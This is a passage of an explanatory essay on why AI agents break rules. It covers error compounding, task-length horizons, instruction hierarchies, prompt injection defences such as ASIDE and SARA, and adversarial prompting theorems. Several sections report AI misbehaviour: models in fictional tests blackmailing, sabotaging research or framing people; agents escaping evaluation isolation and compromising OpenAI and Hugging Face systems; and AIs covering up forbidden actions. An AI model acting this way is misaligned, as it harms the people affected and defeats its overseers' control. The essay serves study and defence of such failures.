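*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the horizon formula from these assumptions and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's. When p is close to 1, the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Improving from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the horizon ten times as long, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Even if all the premises hold, then, there is no fixed limit on task length, but longer tasks require a lower error rate. A business that needs 99 successes in 100 requires a very low rate, as the last column shows.

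In the token version of the argument, it is also hard to decide what counts as an error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the argument precisely for a case where the model must exactly match a single correct response. But an email asking the shop's manager for approval has thousands of acceptable wordings, and most departures from any one of them do no harm.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford University site, accepts the algebra and treats the premises as empirical claims about real systems. This approach seems right, and the evidence differs from premise to premise.

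### Independent steps

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.98. The average step accuracy is 0.99, as in the table's second row. Over 100 steps, the agent completes all the easy tasks and 13 per cent of the hard ones (0.98^100), so it succeeds 57 per cent of the time overall, not the 37 per cent the formula gives. Over 1,000 steps it still succeeds 50 per cent of the time, while the formula gives 0.004 per cent.

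The steps in this mix of tasks are not independent, because an error-free start is evidence that the task is easy. The chance of an error is 1 per cent at the first step, but after 100 steps without an error, it is about 0.23 per cent at the next step.

Mixing tasks of different difficulty in this way can never make the average success rate lower than the formula predicts, but the gain is small at high success rates. The average for the mix falls to 80 per cent after about 25 steps, compared with 22 for independent steps at 0.99. Variation between the steps within a task lowers the success rate. If an agent always gets 99 steps of a task right and always gets the remaining step wrong, its average step accuracy is also 0.99, but it never completes the task.

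Real tasks differ in difficulty. On the software tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4 per cent of attempts on average, and in five out of five attempts 15.5 per cent of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.5 per cent (0.344^5). These figures are for whole attempts rather than steps, but they show how much a calculation from the average can underestimate repeated success when successes cluster.

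*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that there is little reason to expect errors in different tokens to be independent, since each token depends on the earlier ones. The paper also cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a text, which is hard to reconcile with errors accumulating steadily.

### Constant accuracy

Dependence between steps can also lower accuracy. To test whether accuracy stays constant from step to step, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

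All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty was keeping the total up to date while doing both.

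Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. To explain the drop, they considered whether the context had become too long for the model to handle well, or whether the mistakes already in it were causing new ones.

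To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased.

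Self-conditioning begins only after the model has made a mistake, so it does not explain why flawless runs are rare. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the error rate at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.01, increasing c from 0 to 0.02 raises the expected number of errors in 100 steps from 1 to about 3.1. The paper did not fit these parameters to data, so the numbers are only an illustration.

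The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. They also suggest a second reason, which is that the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new turn afresh. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

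Deleting all but the most recent turns helped the ordinary models, but only because continuing a running total requires only the last value. If the shop's agent deleted its earlier turns, it could lose the approval rule.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20 per cent of cases on GAIA, 33 per cent on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. But an agent may repeat a bad search because of the earlier failure or because the task is too hard for it, and the notes don't show which. The test with reasoning models also covered only one model family.

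### Recovery from mistakes

The last premise is that an agent never repairs an error. Suppose instead that it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, independently of one another. The success rate becomes

```
P(success over t steps) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^t
```

If an agent has a probability p = 0.99 of getting each step right and a probability r = 0.9 of correcting each error, it succeeds on 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 per cent if it corrected none. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 693 steps, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but corrects none.

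Some theoretical work assumes that a model can't correct its earlier errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an output is from the correct one and assumes that later tokens never reduce the distance. This is reasonable if the answer must match a reference text word for word, but it doesn't describe an agent that deletes a faulty line of code.

*Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four benchmarks of programming and command-line work. For the programming tasks, it compared the agent's code during the run with repairs known to be correct and measured how much of the nearest repair was still missing. This distance starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced the whole repair. An agent counts as backtracking whenever the distance is above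 its lowest value so far in the run.

An agent can move away from a solution and still reach it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate on SWE-Bench-Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked about three times as high as Claude's. In one run, Gemini deliberately reversed an edit, which uncovered a second bug, and then solved the task.

These data do not show that recovery explains most successes. Opus 4.6 wrote its repair in a single edit in 70 per cent of runs and Gemini did so in 77 per cent, so those runs had little to undo. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 hardly backtracked on a benchmark of larger repairs. The measure also cannot show whether an agent moved away from the solution by accident or because it had recognised a mistake.

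An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Programming is unusually helpful for this because the agent can run the tests, and Opus 4.6 used most of its late tool calls to run them. The shop's refund tool, by contrast, returns the same payment confirmation whether or not a manager approved the refund. If the approval rule has dropped out of the context, the agent can't tell from that confirmation that it made a mistake.

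### How long a task agents can complete

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in one turn of the running-sum task while giving the right total at least 80 per cent of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, processed at most six. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. The test checked only the final total, so mistakes that the model corrected in its reasoning did not count.

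METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time an expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. To calculate it, METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task, then fits a curve relating each agent's results to those times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

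The horizon has grown quickly by this measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

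The individual estimates are rough, partly because there are few long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). The trend is more secure than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

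Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, though it rises steadily outside that range. If agents made errors at a constant rate for each minute that a task takes a human, the 30-minute tasks would offer 15 times as many chances to fail. The finding suggests that length alone is a poor guide to failure, but it doesn't directly test the premise of a constant error rate per step, because human minutes are not agent steps.

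Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons at 80 per cent success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

This record is evidence against LeCun's claim that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. A defender could reply that reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools are a major redesign, but models that reason before answering still write one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed.

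### Actions that cannot be undone

Time horizons measure whether an agent completes its task, but an agent can complete a task and still break a rule. The shop's agent did this when it gave the customer the refund. Correcting a mistake afterwards helps much less when the mistake breaks a rule. If an agent edits the wrong file, it can restore the file, and the finished program will be just as good. But an agent that pays $140 without approval has broken the rule, even if it notices afterwards and the customer returns the money.

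Some rules concern only the result. An agent can break and later satisfy a rule that the program must pass its tests on delivery. The shop's rule concerns the moment of payment. For a rule of that kind, let v_t be the probability of a violation at step t, given that none has happened before. Then

```
P(no violation in t steps) = (1 − v_1) × (1 − v_2) × … × (1 − v_t)
```

This is always true, even if the steps are not independent or their probabilities vary, and no later repair can raise the result. LeCun's third premise is therefore correct for irreversible violations, though it fails for many tasks.

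The other two premises still matter, because v_t varies greatly from step to step. Looking up an order cannot break the refund rule, so v_t is zero at that step. Suppose the agent works through a queue of complaints in 100 steps, three of which are decisions about refunds above $100. If each of those three has the earlier 6.9 per cent chance of an unapproved payment, the chance of at least one violation is about 19 per cent. Applying 6.9 per cent to all 100 steps would wrongly imply that a violation was almost certain. A shop estimating its risk should therefore count only the steps at which the agent could break the rule.

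*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, ranks actions by reversibility, from read-only queries to payments and software releases. Low-risk actions can go ahead with little deliberation, while high-risk ones call for further checks or a person's confirmation. A tool's design partly determines which group an action belongs to. If `issue_refund` held each payment for an hour, an employee could cancel an unapproved refund in that time.

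## What instructions and training do to the distribution

If the shop's agent has a 6.9 per cent chance of paying without approval whenever it handles a large refund, the shop can try to lower that figure through the model itself, either by changing the text the model reads or by using a model with different weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine which logits follow from which context. The probability of an output y is p_θ(y | c), where c is the context, which an instruction changes, and θ is the weights, which training changes.

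### A sentence and an if-statement

The shop put its rule about managers in the description of `issue_refund`, so the rule is part of c. A programmer could also put it in the code behind the tool:

```
if amount > 100 and not manager_approved(order_id):
    return "Not paid: a manager must approve this refund."
```

The computer runs this test on every call, whatever the agent writes. The instruction changes the agent's probabilities (P in the formula for the probability of a whole run), while the if-statement changes the environment's (Q).

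No program executes the sentence in the description. Suppose deleting it would swap the logits of `send` and `issue` at the tool's name, giving `issue` 3 and `send` 1. The probability of `issue` would then be 0.844, compared with 0.114 with the sentence included. The sentence prevents most of the unapproved refunds at that point, but about one draw in nine still selects `issue`.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, keeps much of its guidance, including its security guidance, in text files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) points out that such files guide behaviour without enforcing it, and that later text in the context can override them. The same is true of "skills", which are written descriptions of how to carry out a task. One skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task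 and the rest of the context, although people often mistake a skill for a fixed workflow.

Instructions have one advantage over code because they can cover cases nobody knows how to test for. For example, the shop might not want its agent to promise customers money by email. A programmer would struggle to write a condition that recognises every such promise, but a model told "never promise money in an email" will comply most of the time.

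### How wording changes the odds

An instruction works by shifting logits, so two wordings that mean the same to an employee can affect an agent differently. If rewording the shop's rule left the logit of `issue` at 2 instead of 1, the chance of an unapproved refund at that point would rise from 11 to 26 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues found that reworded instructions still caused problems for many of the models they tested.

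Changing the name a prompt gives an AI can change how the model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under other names than under the name Claude. The paper's explanation is that Anthropic's safety training had associated good behaviour partly with the character called Claude.

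Adding a sentence that urges the model to respect the rules can help or do harm. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on IHEval, a benchmark in which the developer's instructions sometimes conflict with the user's. A system prompt written to make the model favour the developer raised Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts within a single exchange from 28 to 49 per cent, but the same kind of prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score in longer conversations from 31 to 13 per cent. Developers therefore have to test each wording on the model they use.

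Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the context affects the output. They run the model once with the full context and once with one part removed, then compare the two next-token distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

```
JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))
M(i)      = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2
```

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if removing the text changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. For the shop's rule, P is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) with the rule and Q is (0.114, 0.844, 0.042) without it, so the result is about 0.45. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, and the result applies only to one position in one context. The same rule may score close to 0 at a position where the model is copying an order number.

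### Instructions and data in one sequence

The rule is one of many pieces of text that shift the logits. Suppose the record that `look_up_order` returns includes a note from a warehouse clerk that says "Broken items: refund in full, no questions." The clerk wrote it about a different product line and has no authority over refunds. The model receives the shop's rule, the customer's complaint and the clerk's note as tokens in one sequence and processes them with the same weights. It has to infer which of them should govern its behaviour, and it can wrongly treat the clerk's note, which is data, as an instruction.

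Other software can avoid this problem by sending commands and data through separate channels. When a well-designed program sends a customer's text to a database this way, nothing the customer types can become a command. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can never give a language model the same protection. They define a system as separating commands from data only if a trusted component determines each text's origin from the channel it came through, and no text from a data channel can trigger an operation reserved for commands. A model that learns to recognise commands by their content doesn't meet this definition, because whoever writes the data also controls its content. They state as a theorem that, for any such model, some text can make it treat untrusted material as an instruction "with non-zero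 probability".

The theorem is weaker than it looks if it is read only as a claim that the probability of failure is above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples without truncation has some chance of producing the wrong call after any text. The theorem does not establish whether that chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, and its proof is only a sketch. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce the rate of failures, and they do not claim that every deployment will have one. They argue that training cannot guarantee the separation when someone chooses the text to defeat it, and their argument holds on that point.

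Formats such as Harmony mark the start of each message with special tokens, and a harness can encode outside text so that it never produces them. This makes it less convincing to claim that outside text can imitate the tokens marking who is speaking. The model then receives a reliable sign of where each message came from, but it learned in training how to respond to that sign, so whether it responds correctly remains a matter of probability.

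*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Its evidence is that attackers have repeatedly defeated both markers around untrusted text and programs that try to detect instructions hidden in it. These failures are a good reason to distrust any new defence of the same kind, but they don't prove that every future one will fail. The shop has a problem even without attackers, since the clerk who wrote the note meant no harm.

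### Teaching a model whose text counts

Developers usually address this by training the model to rank its sources. Wallace and colleagues proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and data such as tool results. When two texts conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. In the shop, the rule about managers would outrank both the customer's request and the clerk's note.

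Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training small open models to prioritise instructions by source. ISE adds a learned vector to the model's internal representation of each token, according to who wrote it. VerIH uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about which instruction has priority. They also tested their own method, IHDec, which doesn't change the weights. At each step, IHDec measures the influence of each source, and if a lower-ranking source has more influence than a higher-ranking one, it shifts the logits in favour of the higher-ranking one. The table shows the share of IHEval's conflicts that each model handled correctly.

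| Model | Method | Conflict in a single exchange | Conflict in a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IHDec | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | none added | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | IHDec | 43.8% | 41.9% |

Even the best methods left these models wrong about half the time. ISE worsened results in longer conversations, and it lowered Llama's average score from 66 to 39 per cent when the instructions did not conflict. These are small models, and many of the conflicts are over trivial matters, such as which sentence should end a reply, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a leading commercial model would break a refund rule. They do show that a hierarchy learned in short exchanges may not last through long ones, such as most agent runs.

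IHDec counts it as a violation whenever a lower-ranking text has more influence than a higher-ranking one. This is questionable because a text can need more influence without having more authority. In most of the shop's conversations, the customer's message should have more influence than the system prompt because it determines which order to look up. Counting such cases as violations may be why IHDec lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by about five points when the instructions agreed.

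### Marking data inside the model

A different approach changes the model's architecture so that instructions and data are represented differently from the first layer on. A language model first replaces each token ID with a list of several thousand numbers, called an embedding. The word "refund" normally gets the same embedding in the shop's rule as in a clerk's note, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data.

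*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation keeps all the information in the embedding and adds no weights. The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate based on their source. For example, it can treat every external file as data, and nothing written in the file can change that label.

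The model must then learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with inputs and good responses, none of them attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the models on the same examples, with special tokens around the instructions and inputs and a prompt that explained which was which.

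They measured separation with a test from an earlier study by Zverev and others, which found that none of the models it examined reliably separated instructions from data. The test has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and an input. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction or the input. A model scores high if it carries out the probe when it is in the instruction and ignores it when it is in the input. The rotation raised this score by between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The models stayed about as useful, although Mistral's results fell on one of the two measures of usefulness.

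The rotation also reduced the success of prompt injection, in which the model acts on text in the data as if it were an instruction. Averaged across the models, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of text tasks and from 45 to 36 per cent on another. ISE hardly changed these rates.

With ASIDE, the model therefore no longer has to infer where a token came from, but it can still respond wrongly to that information. The remaining failures show that this happens often, at least in small models without safety training. The tests also covered only single exchanges, whereas an agent would read many tool results and write new text based on them. Someone would have to decide whether the agent's summary of a clerk's note counts as an instruction or as data.

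### Why separation would not be enough

A model that never followed instructions in its data would still have to let the data affect its actions. In the espresso refund, the order number came from the customer's message and the amount from the database. If the database wrongly listed the machine at $1,400, a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still propose a refund of $1,400.

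*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent needs the file's identifier for its next call and can get it only from a search result. The same search result might contain a request to send a copy to someone else. A rule against letting data influence actions would block both the identifier, which fills in a detail of the user's request, and the extra recipient, whom the user never authorised.

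An agent should sometimes follow instructions that it finds while working on a task. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. They also describe an agent that is asked to summarise a report of a software problem, finds that the problem depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. Whether such a change of plan is acceptable depends on where the new information came from and how far the change goes, and labelling each token as "instruction" or "data" is not enough to determine either.

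*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, a system that assumes outside text will influence the model and tracks that influence in a separate program. One component checks each tool result for text that suggests an action, and SARA records which actions and arguments came from that text. Before allowing a call with real effects, SARA looks for support in the user's request and in the results of earlier authorised calls. An argument that first appeared in a suspicious place does not become acceptable just because it appears again later. On the benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in at most 0.63 per cent of cases across the four main settings.

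That figure is a measured rate, not a guarantee, because SARA has to interpret texts and can misinterpret them. SARA also treats the user's request as the source of authority, which suits a personal assistant. In the shop, however, the user is the customer, who cannot authorise a $140 refund, so the shop would have to make its own rules the source of authority.

### What training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights to make good example responses more likely in their contexts. For each token of a response, the training program computes the error −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and works out how to change each weight slightly to reduce that error. Suppose the correct token for the tool's name is `send`, and the model gave it a probability of 0.844. The error falls fastest if the logit of `send` rises in proportion to 1 −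 0.844, or 0.156, and the logits of `issue` and `done` fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.114 and 0.042. These corrections shrink as `send` becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The training program changes those three logits by adjusting weights that the model uses for every context, so an example about a broken espresso machine also changes what the model does with a broken kettle or a lost parcel. Researchers call this generalization. Developers depend on it because they cannot train on every message a customer might send, but they cannot directly control how far it extends. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model later receives. An if-statement, by contrast, applies the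 same rule to every refund.

### How far training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues measured generalization on three fictional tests in which the model acts as an agent inside an organisation and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

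| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

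The second row is the most surprising, because training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the tests, removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. To produce the better examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, collected the model's responses, and deleted the instructions before training. The model thus learned to respond as if the instructions were still in the prompt, so their effect now came from its weights instead of its context.

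The advice conversations, in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice without using any tools, differed much more from the tests. Training on them worked as well as training on the large set of scenarios similar to the tests, and took about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers was crucial. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

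Training a model on scenarios similar to a test can make the test less informative without making the model much safer elsewhere. In a broader automated audit, this training did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on similar scenarios. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train that way.

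Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4, in which nearly all the examples were ordinary conversations without tools. The good behaviour these examples taught did not carry over fully to agents. They found that adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing exercises sped up improvement on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

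The effects of this kind of training survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round also aimed at harmless behaviour. It is less clear whether they would survive long training on unrelated tasks such as programming. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

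*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that training can carry over to new settings. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Anthropic adds that the simulated conversations are only a stand-in for real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

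In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a more recent and less encouraging assessment from inside Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This summarizes a researcher's experience rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the weak results that Kutasov and colleagues got from their narrower examples. The two accounts differ mainly on how often developers find training that generalizes better.

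None of these studies trained a model on a shop's $100 limit, and no developer could train a model on every business's rules. The shop therefore has to give the model such a rule as an instruction. Training can give the model a general tendency to follow instructions from whoever is in charge, and the shop depends on that tendency extending to a rule the model was not trained on.

### Agents that broke the rules anyway

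Models seem to be getting better at following constraints, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models they tested broke far fewer than older ones. Serious violations still occur outside simulations. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends part of its time investigating such cases, including what in the context led the model to act as it did.

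*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations. Agents got around their isolation through infrastructure shared with other systems, and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' built-in safeguards for these evaluations, so the incident is weak evidence of how well full safety training would have worked. The isolation also had a gap, even though the evaluation depended on it more than usual with those safeguards reduced.

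The number of violations can rise even as the rate falls. If better training cut the shop's violation rate from 6.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an agent that handled 1,000 large refunds a year would make about one unapproved payment instead of 69. A marketplace that used the same agent for a million large refunds would still make about 1,000 unapproved payments.

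## Whether an unwanted action can be made impossible

Even if training cut the shop's rate of unapproved refunds to 0.1 per cent, the agent would still make one now and then. The shop might therefore want such refunds to be impossible. According to a familiar argument, no agent that runs on a language model can offer that:

1. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability.
2. The probability of a string is a product of such numbers, so every finite string has a positive probability too.
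3. Every tool call that the parser accepts is such a string, so the agent could make any of these calls at any time.
4. Anything with a positive probability will happen if the agent runs often enough.

The outputs with a probability above zero are the support of the distribution, so this is an argument about what the support contains. Everything before the last line is correct for plain sampling from the whole vocabulary, apart from rounding. (In 32-bit arithmetic, a token gets a probability of exactly 0 if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one. Nobody chose those zeros for safety.)

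The argument covers only calls that the parser accepts. If the shop's harness has no tool for deleting a customer's account, no string parses to that action, so its probability is zero whatever the logits are. The unwanted refund is harder to make impossible because the shop wants the agent to be able to make other refunds.

### What truncation removes

Top-k and top-p sampling give most tokens a probability of exactly zero at each step. An agent that samples this way cannot produce a string that requires one of those tokens at that step.

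Truncation assigns these zeros to unlikely tokens, whether or not they are harmful. In the espresso refund, top-p at 0.9 removed `done`, which would have closed the case without paying anyone, and made `issue` slightly more likely. Top-p at 0.9 can never remove a token with a probability above 0.1, because the other tokens' probabilities add up to less than 0.9. Truncation therefore keeps the harmful choices that would occur most often.

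Applying a temperature of 0.5 before truncation would have left only `send` and prevented the refund, but only in that context. When the reasoning doesn't mention approval, an unapproved refund is the more likely outcome, and truncation could make it certain.

A harmful call can also consist entirely of likely tokens. "The order is genuine and the item arrived broken" is ordinary prose, and after it the tool's name, the order number and the amount could each be the model's most likely continuation. To make the refund impossible through truncation, the shop would need to ensure that every string leading to it contains at least one token with zero probability, and there are far too many such strings to check, since they include all the reasoning the model might write first.

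A mask also sets probabilities to zero, but only for tokens the developer has chosen to forbid, whatever probability the model gave them.

### One in a million, a million times

If an action has the same probability p in every run and the runs are independent, then

```
P(at least one in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

This approaches 1 as n grows if p stays constant, but it need not if p falls over time. If the shop keeps improving its agent, and the chance of a violation is 1 per cent in the first month and halves every month, the chance that a violation ever happens is at most 2 per cent, however long the agent runs.

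Even a constant p can be too small to matter. A string of 50 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million has a probability of 10^−300. If a billion agents made a billion runs each, the chance of the string appearing even once would be about 10^−282. If the shop knows only that an action has a positive probability, it can't tell whether to expect the action soon or, in practice, never.

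If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each run, a million runs will produce it once on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63 per cent, and the chance of seeing it two or more times is 26 per cent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probability and number of runs in a footnote, but rounds the chance of at least one occurrence up to 1, which is the expected number. The expected number is a good approximation of that chance only when it is well below 1. It would take about three million runs to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the action.

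The formula also assumes that the events occur independently. An average of one in a million could mean that every run carries the same risk, or that one customer message in a million contains a phrase that always causes a violation. The expected number of violations is the same in both cases, but in the second it would jump if customers started copying the phrase from one another.

### A theorem about chosen prompts

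An action that is extremely unlikely in one context may be likely in another, and strangers write part of an agent's context. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) conclude from a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that any training that weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it altogether "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks". The proof depends on some strong assumptions.

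Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They treat the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of two components:

```
P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊
```

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The theorem requires α to be above zero and P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also stay distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, the natural log of each new sentence's probability must on average be at least β higher under P₋ than under P₊.

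A prompt s changes the weight of the bad component from α to

```
w(s) = α P₋(s) / (α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s))
```

which is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. If α is one in a billion and the prompt is a billion times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the new weight is about one half. A prompt that favours P₋ still more strongly makes the whole model behave almost exactly like P₋. The theorem states that some prompt brings the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

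```
(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)
```

With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the length is about five sentences. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. If training made α exactly zero, the theorem would no longer apply.

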